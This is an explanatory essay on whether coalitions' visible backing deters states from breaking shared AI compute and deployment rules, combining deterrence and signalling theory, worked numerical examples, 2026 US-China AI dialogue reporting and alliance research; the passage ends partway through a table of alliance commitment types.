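# Whether visible coalition backing deters states from breaking shared technology rules

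## The question, its terms and the rules that exist

States that want to limit a dangerous technology can agree on a shared rule, either by treaty or by passing matching national laws. No authority above them can enforce it. A state that finds the rule too burdensome may break it, and the outcome depends on what the others are prepared to do. Coalition backing is the readiness of several states to make sacrifices to punish or block a breach. Governments can show that readiness beforehand, through treaties, stationed forces, joint statements, penalty laws or rehearsals, in the hope of preventing a breach. Political scientists have long studied whether such displays work for military alliances and economic sanctions, but there is hardly any record to study for limits on artificial intelligence (AI).

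Suppose six states have agreed not to train any AI system with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations unless inspectors from the other states have examined the project first. Five of them have publicly declared that they will respond to a breach together, by halting chip sales to the offender and closing their markets to its AI products. The sixth state might then break the agreement openly, by announcing a run of 3 × 10^26 operations and citing national security, or secretly, by starting the same run in a data centre whose purpose it has misreported.

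Does the partners' open support change what the sixth state chooses, or would that state have made the same choice without it? If the support does matter, does it work through fear of the penalty, the loss of chips that the run needs, or the discomfort of standing alone? What would make the threat believable, when each of the five would lose sales by carrying it out and may hope that the other four will act instead?

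The sixth state in this example is the rival, the state whose breach the coalition wants to prevent. The United States and China could each be the rival, since the term doesn't refer to a particular country. A breach by the rival is a defection, and so is an outright refusal to accept a rule that others keep.

### Deterrence and its varieties

Deterrence means discouraging an act before it happens. The five partners attempt it when they warn the sixth before the run starts. Compellence means making a state stop or reverse something it has already begun, as when the five demand in the third week that the sixth shut the run down. The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word in *Arms and Influence* (1966) and thought compellence was usually harder. A state that never starts a run need not admit that a threat influenced it, whereas a state that halts one visibly gives way. Compellence is also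 difficult after an AI run finishes, because the owner can easily copy the model's weights, the file of numbers that the run produces. Partners can demand that the owner delete the file, but they would struggle to confirm that no copy survives.

Glenn Snyder, writing about nuclear and conventional forces in the late 1950s, distinguished deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. Denial prevents the act from succeeding, as when partners who control the supply of chips withhold them and the rival cannot finish its training run. Under punishment, the rival can finish the run, but the partners then close their markets to it. A rival can judge a threat of denial mainly by looking at what the partners control, but to judge a threat of punishment it has to guess how much they would be willing to suffer to carry it out, which is much harder to observe.

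Deterrence is also classified by timing, and the usual terms come from Patrick Morgan's work of the 1970s. General deterrence discourages challenges in ordinary times, as when a penalty law stays in force for years while nobody plans a breach. Immediate deterrence discourages a particular challenge that a rival is already threatening, as when the partners send a joint warning because a new data centre is about to start a forbidden run.

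Extended deterrence protects a third party. The standard example is the American promise to defend West Germany during the Cold War. In the imagined case, the equivalent would be a promise by four of the five partners to compensate the smallest if the rival cut off mineral exports to it to frighten it out of the coalition. Such promises are easy to doubt because the state that makes them must accept harm for another's sake.

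States also defect in different ways. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested nuclear devices openly in 1998. Other governments could penalise India, but they could not accuse it of breaking a promise under that treaty. North Korea joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a device in 2006. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly ran a large weapons programme while a party to it.

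Partners can hold a member to terms that it accepted, perhaps including the penalties, and they can withdraw the benefits of membership. An outsider has accepted no terms, and third countries may see the same penalties as plain coercion. After an open breach, everyone knows the facts and only the response is in doubt, but the chance of hiding a breach weakens the threat before anyone has to carry it out. If the rival puts the chance of discovery at one in five and simply weighs penalties by their probability, it will count even a penalty certain to follow discovery at only a fifth of its full size.

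### Compute rules and deployment rules

Compute is the calculating capacity behind an AI system: the chips, the data centres that house them and the number of operations they perform. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. A compute rule limits the chips, the data centres or the amount of calculation that developers may use to train or run AI systems.

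Two separate estimates of a run's size are possible. The hardware gives one of them:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds of running time

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and working at 40 per cent of that speed, performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. It passes the limit of 10^26 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and completes the rival's planned run of 3 × 10^26 operations in about 87 days.

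The other estimate uses the size of the model and the amount of text it was trained on. Training the most common designs takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or fragment of a word in the training text). Two of these produce a prediction and four work out the correction. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, needs about 10^26 operations. An inspector who knows the chip count and the running time can check a developer's account of its model against the hardware, and vice versa.

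There are also physical reasons to base a rule on compute. A site with 100,000 such chips draws more than 100 megawatts, including cooling and networking, and only a few firms can make the chips. Neither is true of data or ideas for better algorithms, which people can send by email.

A count of operations is only an indirect measure of the danger a system poses, though. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so a fixed limit permits more capable systems every year. A developer can also stay under the limit in training and use more operations later, by letting the finished system reason longer about each task, or it can train a new model on the outputs of an older one. Negotiators would have to decide which of these operations count toward the limit. They would also have to revise the limit regularly, which would give reluctant members a new chance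 to object each time.

A deployment rule governs which AI systems may be used, by whom and for what purposes, including military ones. It might, for example, require a human officer to approve each strike. Breaking such a rule may take no new equipment, since a software team can remove the confirmation step in an afternoon and run the same model on the same chips. Partners can seldom prevent such a breach by withholding something, so they must rely on punishment, and the proof they need will probably be in a military's own logs. They do have one advantage over partners enforcing a compute rule. A government can restore the confirmation step, so demanding that it stop is still useful after the breach, while demanding that it undo a finished training run may achieve nothing.

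### Laws, controls and voluntary commitments

Legislators already use training compute to decide which AI developers have extra duties. Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and requires developers above it to publish information about their models. The largest firms must also publish a safety framework. Neither law caps the compute a developer may use. China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) regulate deployment, requiring providers of services to the public that can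 sway opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

American export controls limit the compute available in China. Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could obtain under licence in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. China never accepted this limit, so it is not a shared rule in the sense used here, however effective it may be.

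Other agreements among several states are either voluntary or silent on compute. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds of intolerable risk and to hold back models that crossed them. Dozens of governments have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, but it has no legal force. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, binds its parties to principles of human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not address compute. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, relaying the *South China Morning Post*, reported that China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement in November 2026 supporting multilateral governance of military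 AI and a role for the United Nations in it. At the same time, the Dutch foreign minister insisted that export controls were his country's decision and opposed an American bill to tighten them.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have so far mainly agreed to talk. Officials held a first session on AI in September 2026, during the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, President Xi Jinping visited Washington, where he and President Donald Trump agreed to establish a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) put the next round in November. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use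 the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Beijing's announcement used "AI".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, described its purpose on 10 November in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems and warned against illusions about their differences. His stated aims did not include limits on what either country may build.

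The incident channel addresses a narrower problem. If AI agents from one country broke into the other's infrastructure, it is unclear how the first government would persuade the second that it had not ordered an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this problem in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* presents his point alongside questions from Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, about whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the line. An incident could be a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. When governments are enforcing a shared rule, such a channel could help them tell an accident from a defection, but only as far as each government chose to tell the truth over it.

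Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no AI should launch a major military operation by itself. Taken at face value, this is a deployment rule, and it is broader than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden, which reserved decisions on nuclear weapons for humans.

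However, the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but named no military limits, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The report also raises the question of whether a human would have to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The only record is one side's oral account of a conversation, so a partner state that wanted to punish a breach would have no text to cite.

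Washington's broader position is also hard to read. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relayed a Fox News report that Trump, after speaking with Xi, said both leaders wanted regulations. But at the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. His administration had tightened its chip controls that week and restricted Chinese firms' remote access to AI servers. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over chips and export controls stayed open after the meeting.

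The Shenzhen summit does not seem to have counted as the November round of the dialogue. Five days after the summit, the caption to Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave the next session as due that month. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a session for the 27th and that preparations were under way within the trade consultations. As of 24 November, the round was most likely still to come.

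No binding multilateral rule limits the compute that may go into an AI system. Researchers have drafted such agreements, but no government has signed one. Before the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". No coalition has therefore tried to deter a breach of a compute rule, and any claim that open support would work there has to be inferred from alliances, naval deployments, sanctions and trade controls. The inference is strongest for a breach that the rival announces, because the partners then know about it, much as they would know about an invasion or a seizure of ships. It is much weaker for a training run that passes the limit in 29 days inside an ordinary-looking building, which the partners may not detect.

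## How partners' support changes a rival's decision

The sixth state in the imagined agreement wants to train a system with three times the permitted compute. On the simplest account of its decision, it compares what it would gain from the run with the penalty it expects to suffer, and it breaks the rule if

gain > chance of detection × expected penalty after detection

If the partners decide separately and their penalties add up, the expected penalty after detection is the number of partners multiplied by the chance that each one joins and by the penalty each one imposes.

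In an invented example, the run is worth 10 to the rival, the partners would detect it with probability 0.7, and each of the five partners would impose a penalty of 4 if it joined the response. The rival believes each partner would join with probability 0.6, so it expects a penalty of 5 × 0.6 × 4 = 12 if detected, or 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 overall. Because 8.4 is less than 10, it breaks the rule. If it instead believes each partner would join with probability 0.8, the expected penalty rises to 16 if detected and 11.2 overall, so it complies. The expected penalty exceeds the value of the run once the probability of each partner joining is above about 0.71.

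The partners' support makes no difference to a rival whose gain is far from that tipping point. A rival that expected to gain 3 would keep the rule at either probability. A rival that expected to gain 15 would break it even if all five partners were certain to act, because the expected penalty cannot exceed 0.7 × 20 = 14. So the fact that a state keeps a rule does not by itself prove that the coalition deterred it.

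The inequality also assumes that a penalised rival keeps its gain, as it would if it had finished the run and copied the weights. In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, Aambø (2026) assumes instead that a response also takes away the attacker's gain. If R is the chance of a response, B the benefit of an unanswered attack and C the penalty from a response, the attacker expects (1 − R) × B − R × C and attacks only if R is below B / (B + C). With a benefit of 10 and a penalty of 20, a one-in-three chance of a response is enough to deter. If the attacker kept its gain, the chance would have to be one in two. Partners who can stop a run halfway, for example by cutting off rented servers, can therefore deter with a less believable threat than partners who can only punish afterwards.

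### When the penalty needs all five

Partners' penalties do not always add up. If four partners stop selling chips to the rival but the fifth sells it as many as it wants, the embargo may do the rival almost no harm. Suppose the full penalty of 20 takes effect only if all five join. If each partner independently joins with probability 0.6, all five will join about 8 per cent of the time (0.6^5). At 0.8, all five will join about 33 per cent of the time. After allowing for detection, the rival expects a penalty of only 1.1 at the lower probability and 4.6 at the higher one, so it defects in both cases. To deter it, each partner would have to be about 93.5 per cent likely to join.

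A leader can change this. If four partners do whatever the fifth does, and the fifth acts with probability 0.8, all five act with probability 0.8 and the expected penalty returns to 11.2. The penalty rises without any partner becoming more determined, because the partners now either all act or all fail to act.

Following a leader is a disadvantage when any one partner could stop the breach alone. Suppose each of the five partners makes a component the run needs. If each decides independently and has a 60 per cent chance of withholding its component, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one will. If they all follow a leader, the chance is 60 per cent, and the rival has only one government to win over. Aambø compared voting rules for a coalition of four and found that leaving the decision to a single country was the worst.

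Real partners are only partly independent. Aambø concedes that his assumption of independence is unrealistic, since allies share intelligence and argue before they decide. Their willingness to act may also depend on how many others they expect to join. In the model of NATO in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), cooperation can hold if a critical number of members enforce a norm, but defection spreads if too few do. A rival facing such a coalition could try to persuade each member that the others will stay out. But the paper's data come from 3,604 games played by eight AI models, so they are weak evidence about governments. The AI models escalated less often when Russia acted as a spoiler (16.1 per cent of cases, compared with 22.2 per cent), the reverse of the paper's prediction.

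### What visibility adds

A rival cannot observe how likely a partner is to join, so it acts on its own estimate, and visible backing deters only if it raises that estimate. If the partners are 80 per cent likely to join but the rival believes the figure is 60 per cent, a convincing display would prevent a breach that the rival would otherwise commit. If the rival already believes 80 per cent, the display adds nothing. If it overestimates how likely hesitant partners are to join, they are better off without a display, because a poorly attended joint exercise could reveal their hesitation.

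A display of support may raise the rival's estimate without deterring the rival. An increase from 0.6 to 0.7 brings the expected penalty to 9.8, slightly less than the gain of 10.

Partners could also show the rival their plans in private. A confidential briefing on a penalty law that is ready to pass might change the rival's estimate as much as a summit declaration would. The main advantage of publicity is that it can make backing down embarrassing for the partners, and so make them more likely to follow through.

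### Signals that cost something

Even a partner that would do nothing has a reason to sound determined, so the rival has good grounds to discount what partners say. A signal is more informative if a state that did not mean it would be unlikely to send it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways cost can make insincere signals less likely.

A sunk-cost signal is expensive to send, whatever happens later. Suppose one partner cares a great deal about the compute rule and would gain 8 if the rival held back, while another cares little and would gain 3. Each considers paying 5 for a permanent inspection centre. Even if building the centre were certain to make the rival hold back, only the first partner would gain more than it spent. The rival can therefore treat the spending as evidence that a partner cares a great deal about the rule, even if the centre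 does nothing to make a later penalty cheaper or more effective.

A hand-tying signal does a partner little harm at first but penalizes it for backing down later. A partner that would lose 5 in chip sales by enforcing the rule, and nothing by staying out, has no reason to enforce it. If its leader has publicly pledged to enforce the rule and would lose 6 in support at home by breaking that pledge, enforcement becomes the smaller loss. Unlike sinking costs, which reveals what a partner already wants, tying hands can make an unwilling partner willing to enforce the rule.

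In the equilibria of Fearon's models, where neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. To see why the risk rises, suppose a law obliges five governments to cut off chip sales once inspectors report a run above the compute limit, and the report turns out to rest on a disputed reading of the power meters. With their hands tied, the governments would find it hard to wait for a second inspection. Fearon was puzzled that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in his models does not seem to work in every real case.

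Real signals usually combine the two mechanisms. Mobilising troops costs money immediately, but it also improves the odds of winning and makes retreat embarrassing. *International Institutions* (Martin 2010) discusses institutions as both commitments and costly signals. A partner that joined a compute treaty might similarly pay to change its laws and then face consequences if it ignored them.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argued that Fearon's pair of mechanisms is incomplete. He adds instalment costs, which fall in the future whether or not a challenge comes. One example is the upkeep of a NATO nuclear base, which he puts at roughly $260 million a year. He also describes reducible costs, which a state pays at the start but can recover by carrying out its threat. For example, a partner might pay a deposit into a common fund and get it back after imposing the agreed penalty.

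In Quek's experiments, sunk-cost, hand-tying and instalment signals were more credible than free signals only when their costs were high. Reducible costs raised credibility even when they were low. Experiments are a rough guide to how governments judge one another, but if the pattern holds, a coalition would gain little from a series of modest gestures.

### What a rival can learn from one ship

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in the rival's belief. Suppose each of the five partners can send a ship to a joint patrol that intercepts smuggled chips. The rival starts with a belief of 0.5 that a given partner is resolved, meaning that it would join the penalty, and it knows that resolved partners send a ship 90 per cent of the time. How much it should learn from seeing one depends on how often unresolved partners send one too:

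belief after seeing the ship = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × chance that an unresolved partner sends one)

If unresolved partners send a ship 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because the patrol is cheap and good for publicity, the rival's belief that the partners are resolved rises to 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. If they send one only 20 per cent of the time, it rises to 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82.

We can put these beliefs into the decision inequality if we again assume that penalties add up and that unresolved partners never join. Before any ship sails, the rival expects a penalty of 0.7 × 5 × 0.5 × 4 = 7. Five ships on the cheap patrol raise that to 8.4, which is not enough to make the rival keep the rule. Five ships on the expensive patrol look the same but raise the expected penalty to about 11.5, and the rival keeps the rule.

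If resolved and unresolved partners are equally likely to sign a joint statement, a signature leaves the rival's belief that a partner is resolved at 0.5. If unresolved partners never send ships, a single ship makes the rival certain that the partner who sent it is resolved, as in Fearon's equilibria without bluffing. When unresolved partners send ships 20 per cent of the time, the rival's belief falls to about 0.11 for a partner that sends none. Organising a visible patrol is therefore risky for a coalition that isn't sure who will take part.

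### Milder threats for the sake of partners

A state that leads a coalition has to convince the rival and also keep its partners. Wolford (2014), in *Showing Restraint, Signaling Resolve*, shows that these two aims can conflict. In his model, a leader wants a target to believe that it would fight. Expensive preparations would convince the target, but the leader also wants help from a partner that will stay only if the war does not become too costly. To keep that partner, the leader may have to threaten less than it is willing to do.

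The outcome depends on the target's strength. Against a weaker target, a determined leader may decide that keeping its partner matters more than proving its resolve. Wolford, in *Weak Threats Outweigh Strong Allies*, gives the example of preparing a bombing campaign rather than an invasion. The target does not find the signal credible and refuses to give way, which leads to a war that would not have broken out if the leader had been unable to build a coalition.

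Against a strong target, the leader needs its partner's military help more. An irresolute leader then avoids bluffing, because a threat big enough to impress the target would drive the partner away. This makes war less likely. A resolute leader can still prove its determination by giving up the partner's support.

A long list of partners openly supporting a technology rule may mean that the leader had to make a milder threat to get them to sign. Suppose 90 per cent of resolved leaders and 20 per cent of unresolved ones would threaten a total ban on chip sales, while 90 per cent of resolved leaders and 60 per cent of unresolved ones would threaten a ban on only the newest chips. If the leader chooses the milder ban to please partners, the rival's belief that the leader is resolved rises to 0.60 instead of 0.82, as it did when the cheap patrol replaced the expensive one. The milder ban would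 also hurt the rival less. The Dutch foreign minister's opposition to a stricter American bill on export controls suggests that partners with sales to lose do want milder measures.

*How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2024) models demands that require no sacrifice to make. In the model, a larger demand can raise an adversary's estimate of a state's resolve, and a compromise offer leads the adversary to think that the state would concede still more. States make compromise offers anyway, and a coalition might do the same to avoid losing a member.

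A coalition leader has ways to keep its partners other than softening its threat. In *The Politics of Military Coalitions*, Wolford lists direct payments and a share in the spoils of victory alongside compromises over strategy. If the leader of a compute coalition compensated chip makers in partner countries for lost sales, it would have less need to soften the threat. Paying in advance would also make the compensation a sunk cost.

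States outside the coalition can create the same difficulty. *War and diplomacy on the world stage* models a state that wants diplomatic support, or at least no opposition, from third parties. If their opposition would make war modestly worse for the state, it discourages risky bluffing. If their opposition would make war much worse, a state that is willing to fight may hide its willingness to win their support, which leaves its enemy unconvinced. A coalition runs this risk when it courts uncommitted governments by stressing its reluctance to impose penalties.

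### How backing can backfire

A rival may see a coalition that claims to enforce a rule as an attempt to hold it down. If the rival then wants the system for protection against the coalition, its gain from a breach in the example might rise from 10 to 12, and an expected penalty of 11.2 would no longer be enough to deter it. Other states may also side with the rival. Wolford's book examines when outsiders respond to a coalition by forming their own, for fear that its members will stay together and threaten them next. Researchers who test historical data disagree about whether defensive alliances provoke or deter, and *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* suggests that the answer depends on the two sides' recent history.

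Penalties also deter less if the rival expects to suffer them anyway. Suppose it believes that the partners will restrict its chip supply, a loss of 2, even if it obeys the rule. If it expects to lose 11.2 in total after a breach, that is only 9.2 more than it would lose by complying, which is not enough to deter it, so it breaks the rule. The partners therefore need to pair their threat with a believable promise not to penalize the rival if it complies. Washington would find it hard to make that promise to Beijing on compute, because American chip controls already restrict China without any shared rule.

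Protected states can also cause trouble. A state with a guarantee of help has less to lose from a confrontation and may become less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013), in *Ally provocateur*, found that states dissatisfied with the status quo started more conflicts when they held unconditional promises of defence. In the compute coalition, the smallest partner might accuse the rival on weak evidence because the others had promised to cover its losses if the rival cut off its minerals.

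However, Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, argue that the same recklessness can prevent war. In their model, a challenger threatens a target, which can give up the disputed stakes or fight. Suppose the stakes are worth 0.5, where 1 is everything the target has, and the challenger would win a war with probability 0.3. The target fights only if its cost of war is below 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If an ally promises aid worth 0.5 if war breaks out, the target fights at any cost below 0.7.

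The challenger doesn't know the target's cost. If it thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the promise raises the chance of resistance from 20 to 70 per cent. With a war cost of 0.6 for the challenger, its expected payoff from making the threat falls from 0.34 to −0.06, so it makes no threat and the ally never has to send the aid. These numbers are invented, and the model assumes that everyone believes the promise, which is the hardest part to achieve in practice. Still, the example shows that a guarantee can both embolden a small partner and protect it.

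Governments often try to restrain the states they protect by making their promises conditional or vague. During the July 1914 crisis, the British foreign minister Sir Edward Grey would neither promise Germany neutrality nor give France and Russia a firm guarantee. Benson notes in *Constructing International Security* that many people have blamed such vagueness for wars, though he takes seriously the claim that ambiguity can preserve peace. In a compute coalition, a vague promise might restrain the smallest partner, but it would also make the rival think the others were less likely to act. A conditional promise weakens deterrence less. For example, the others could promise to compensate the partner only if inspectors from at least two countries had confirmed the breach.

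A rival may break the limit before the coalition is ready to respond. At that stage, it may put the chance of each partner acting at 0.6, and a breach will leave it 1.6 better off. If it expects that chance to rise to 0.8 once a treaty takes effect, it has a reason to break the limit now. The forbidden run in the earlier example takes about 87 days, so a public announcement that joint penalties will begin in six months leaves time for two such runs. The partners could agree on provisional penalties before announcing anything, but they would have to negotiate quietly when they most want to display their unity.

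A rival may also fear the coalition's strongest member more than the coalition itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage from powerful AI and could use it to violate a weaker state's sovereignty. The weaker state does not know whether the stronger one would do so. It observes a signal and then decides whether to start a preventive conflict before the advantage arrives. In this model the stronger state has to signal restraint, whereas deterring states are usually advised to signal resolve. A coalition leader that continues its own frontier AI work while threatening others over theirs would have to signal both restraint and resolve.

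The last problem is free-riding within the coalition. Deterring a breach benefits every partner, including those that contributed nothing. Suppose a partner must give up 2 units of value to enforce the rule, and each of the five partners gains 1 as a result. The group gains 5 in total, but no partner will act alone because it would lose more than it gained. If one large partner instead gains 3, it will enforce the rule by itself, and the other four can benefit without contributing.

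Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, worked out this logic for NATO. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that value defence differently. In their simplest case, Big Atlantis buys as much as it would have bought alone, and Little Atlantis buys nothing. The alliance gets less defence than is best for its members, and the larger ally bears a disproportionate share of the cost. They allowed an exception in extreme danger, when a country may put everything it saves through its allies' efforts back into defence. Britain, for example, maintained its war effort as American strength grew between 1941 and 1944.

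Enforcing a compute rule would probably be harder than sharing the cost of defence. A NATO member that underspends gets protection for free, but a partner that ignores a chip embargo can also win the orders that the others turn down. The rival can anticipate this. If it concludes that only one of the five would act, even if that one is certain to, the expected penalty in the additive example falls to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, however many states sign the agreement.

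### Prizes that no penalty can match

Partners can make a threat more believable only until the rival is certain that they will act. After that, they can strengthen deterrence only by detecting violations sooner or imposing heavier penalties, and both have limits. For example, if five partners can together impose a loss of at most 20 units, the threat of punishment cannot deter a violation worth more than 20 to the rival, even with perfect detection.

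AI could offer prizes of that size. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries developing artificial general intelligence, AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. When the advantage of getting there first exceeds the perceived risks of haste, both tend to accelerate, even though both might do better by holding back together. When the perceived risks are greater, cooperation becomes more stable, although the countries may still race.

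The gain from breaking a rule can also weaken the penalty for it. A state that gained a decisive advantage might be able to stop its former partners from punishing it, so their response could come too late even if they kept every promise to respond.

Partners may therefore achieve more by reducing what a rival gains from a breach. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) asks which kind of agreement would give the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning the race. Suppose winning is worth 500 and a breach raises the rival's chance by 10 percentage points. The breach is then worth 50, far more than the five partners could take away. If the agreement's terms reduce the increase to 2 points, the breach is worth 10, and partners who would each join with probability 0.8 can deter it. Partners might achieve this reduction by keeping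 stocks of advanced chips small in every country or by making sure that they could restart their own programmes quickly.

A penalty that deters a breach in the first year of an agreement may fail in the third, even if partners are just as willing to act. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a pause in frontier development agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Chips accumulate during the pause, so a government that broke it secretly would need less and less time to catch up. In Gan's illustrative calculation, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. As the time left to respond shrinks, deterrence requires more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one side. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it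 makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These dates depend on payoffs Gan assumed, but the same problem would affect any compute rule that lets chip stocks grow.

Denial avoids some of this difficulty, because a rival that cannot finish its training run never gets the advantage it wanted. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses an extreme version called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states deter one another from building superintelligent AI by threatening to derail those projects through covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attack. It warns that if large, state-backed projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

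## What alliances and stationed forces have deterred

Defence pacts, treaties in which states promise to help one another against an attack, provide the longest record of backing that rivals could see in advance. Governments have signed more than 200 since 1815, and political scientists have compared them with the confrontations that followed. If visible backing deters rivals by raising the penalty they expect, states with these pacts should have faced fewer challenges than similar states without them.

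Researchers usually count militarised interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. These range from a show of force at a border to a full war. The usual unit of analysis is the directed dyad-year, which pairs one possible attacker with one possible target in one year. For 1880, Germany as a possible attacker of France and France as a possible attacker of Germany are separate observations.

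### The argument over defence pacts

Early studies of alliances and war found no clear pattern. *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (Leeds 2003) separated treaties by what they promised and examined pairs of potential attackers and targets year by year from 1816 to 1944. A potential attacker was less likely to start a dispute if the target's allies had promised to defend it. It was more likely to start one if its own allies had promised to join the attack, or if outside powers had promised to stay out. *Unpacking Alliances* (Benson 2011) re-estimated the deterrent effect in Leeds's data and found it real but relatively small.

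Jesse Johnson and Leeds then extended the period to 2001 and covered the whole world. Rice University's press release *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011) reported their finding that a country that entered a defence pact was less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others. This does not contradict the evidence on moral hazard, which concerned dissatisfied states with unconditional promises. Most members of defence pacts are not dissatisfied and do not have such promises.

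The release suggested, based on the finding, that a NATO commitment to Georgia would make war with Russia less likely. Georgia also shows the danger of the period before a promise takes effect. In April 2008 NATO announced that Georgia would one day become a member but set no date, and four months later Russia and Georgia were at war. Analysts still dispute how much the announcement contributed to the war.

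In *Do Alliances Really Deter*, Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015) tested deterrence against the "steps-to-war" view, which holds that a new alliance alarms the other side and prompts it to arm or find allies of its own. Each observation covered ten years. They recorded whether a state formed an alliance in the fifth year and compared how often conflict occurred before and after.

Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* reports that Kenwick and his co-authors found new defensive alliances tended to precede more disputes and more wars between 1816 and 1945. Between 1945 and 2000, new alliances tended to precede fewer disputes but no fewer wars. The findings for the nuclear era do not support the claim that alliances do not deter at all, though people often cite the work as evidence for it. Kenwick and his co-authors also conceded that they had not fully accounted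 for which states choose to form alliances, so they could not claim that the alliances caused the conflicts.

Leeds and Johnson (2017) replied in *Theory, data, and deterrence* that their result survived many of the changes in research design. They argued that the change that made a difference might suit a test of the steps-to-war view but did not suit a test of deterrence. They also thought that both sides could be partly right. A pact might, for example, push a rival into an arms race over a decade and still make its members less attractive targets in any given year.

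In *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?*, James Morrow tried to identify when alliances provoke and when they deter. He used a formal model to show that researchers on both sides of the debate had included cases that could not help settle it. When he reanalysed both sets of data, alliances seemed to provoke only when the opposing states had no recent history of conflict or alliances, and to deter when they had one. Morrow called this evidence only suggestive, but the pattern makes some sense. An established rival already expects opposition, so it learns more from a new treaty about its opponents' resolve than about their hostility, whereas a state that had not thought of itself as a target may mainly learn that it has become one.

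### Which promises deter

Benson doubted that "defensive" was a precise enough category, because researchers had applied it to very different treaties. Britain's agreement with Poland in August 1939 allowed action before any German attack if either party considered its independence under threat. The 1954 treaty between the United States and Taiwan committed each side only to act "in accordance with its constitutional processes", which left Congress free to refuse. Benson sorted 319 commitments by their purpose (deterrence or compellence) and by what would trigger them. He then estimated how each type affected the chance of a dispute in 172,196 directed dyad-years between 1816 and 2000.

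| Type of commitment | What the allies promise | Number | Change in the chance of a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional deterrent | Help if an adversary attacks | 139 | 18% lower against the member |
| Unconditional deterrent | Help against a threat, possibly before any attack | 64 | 25% higher against the member |
| Probabilistic deterrent | Help that an ally may decide to withhold | 64 | No clear change |
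| Conditional compellent | Force if an adversary refuses a stated demand | 19 | No clear change |
| Unconditional compellent | Help in any war, whoever starts it | 33 | 249% higher, started by the member |

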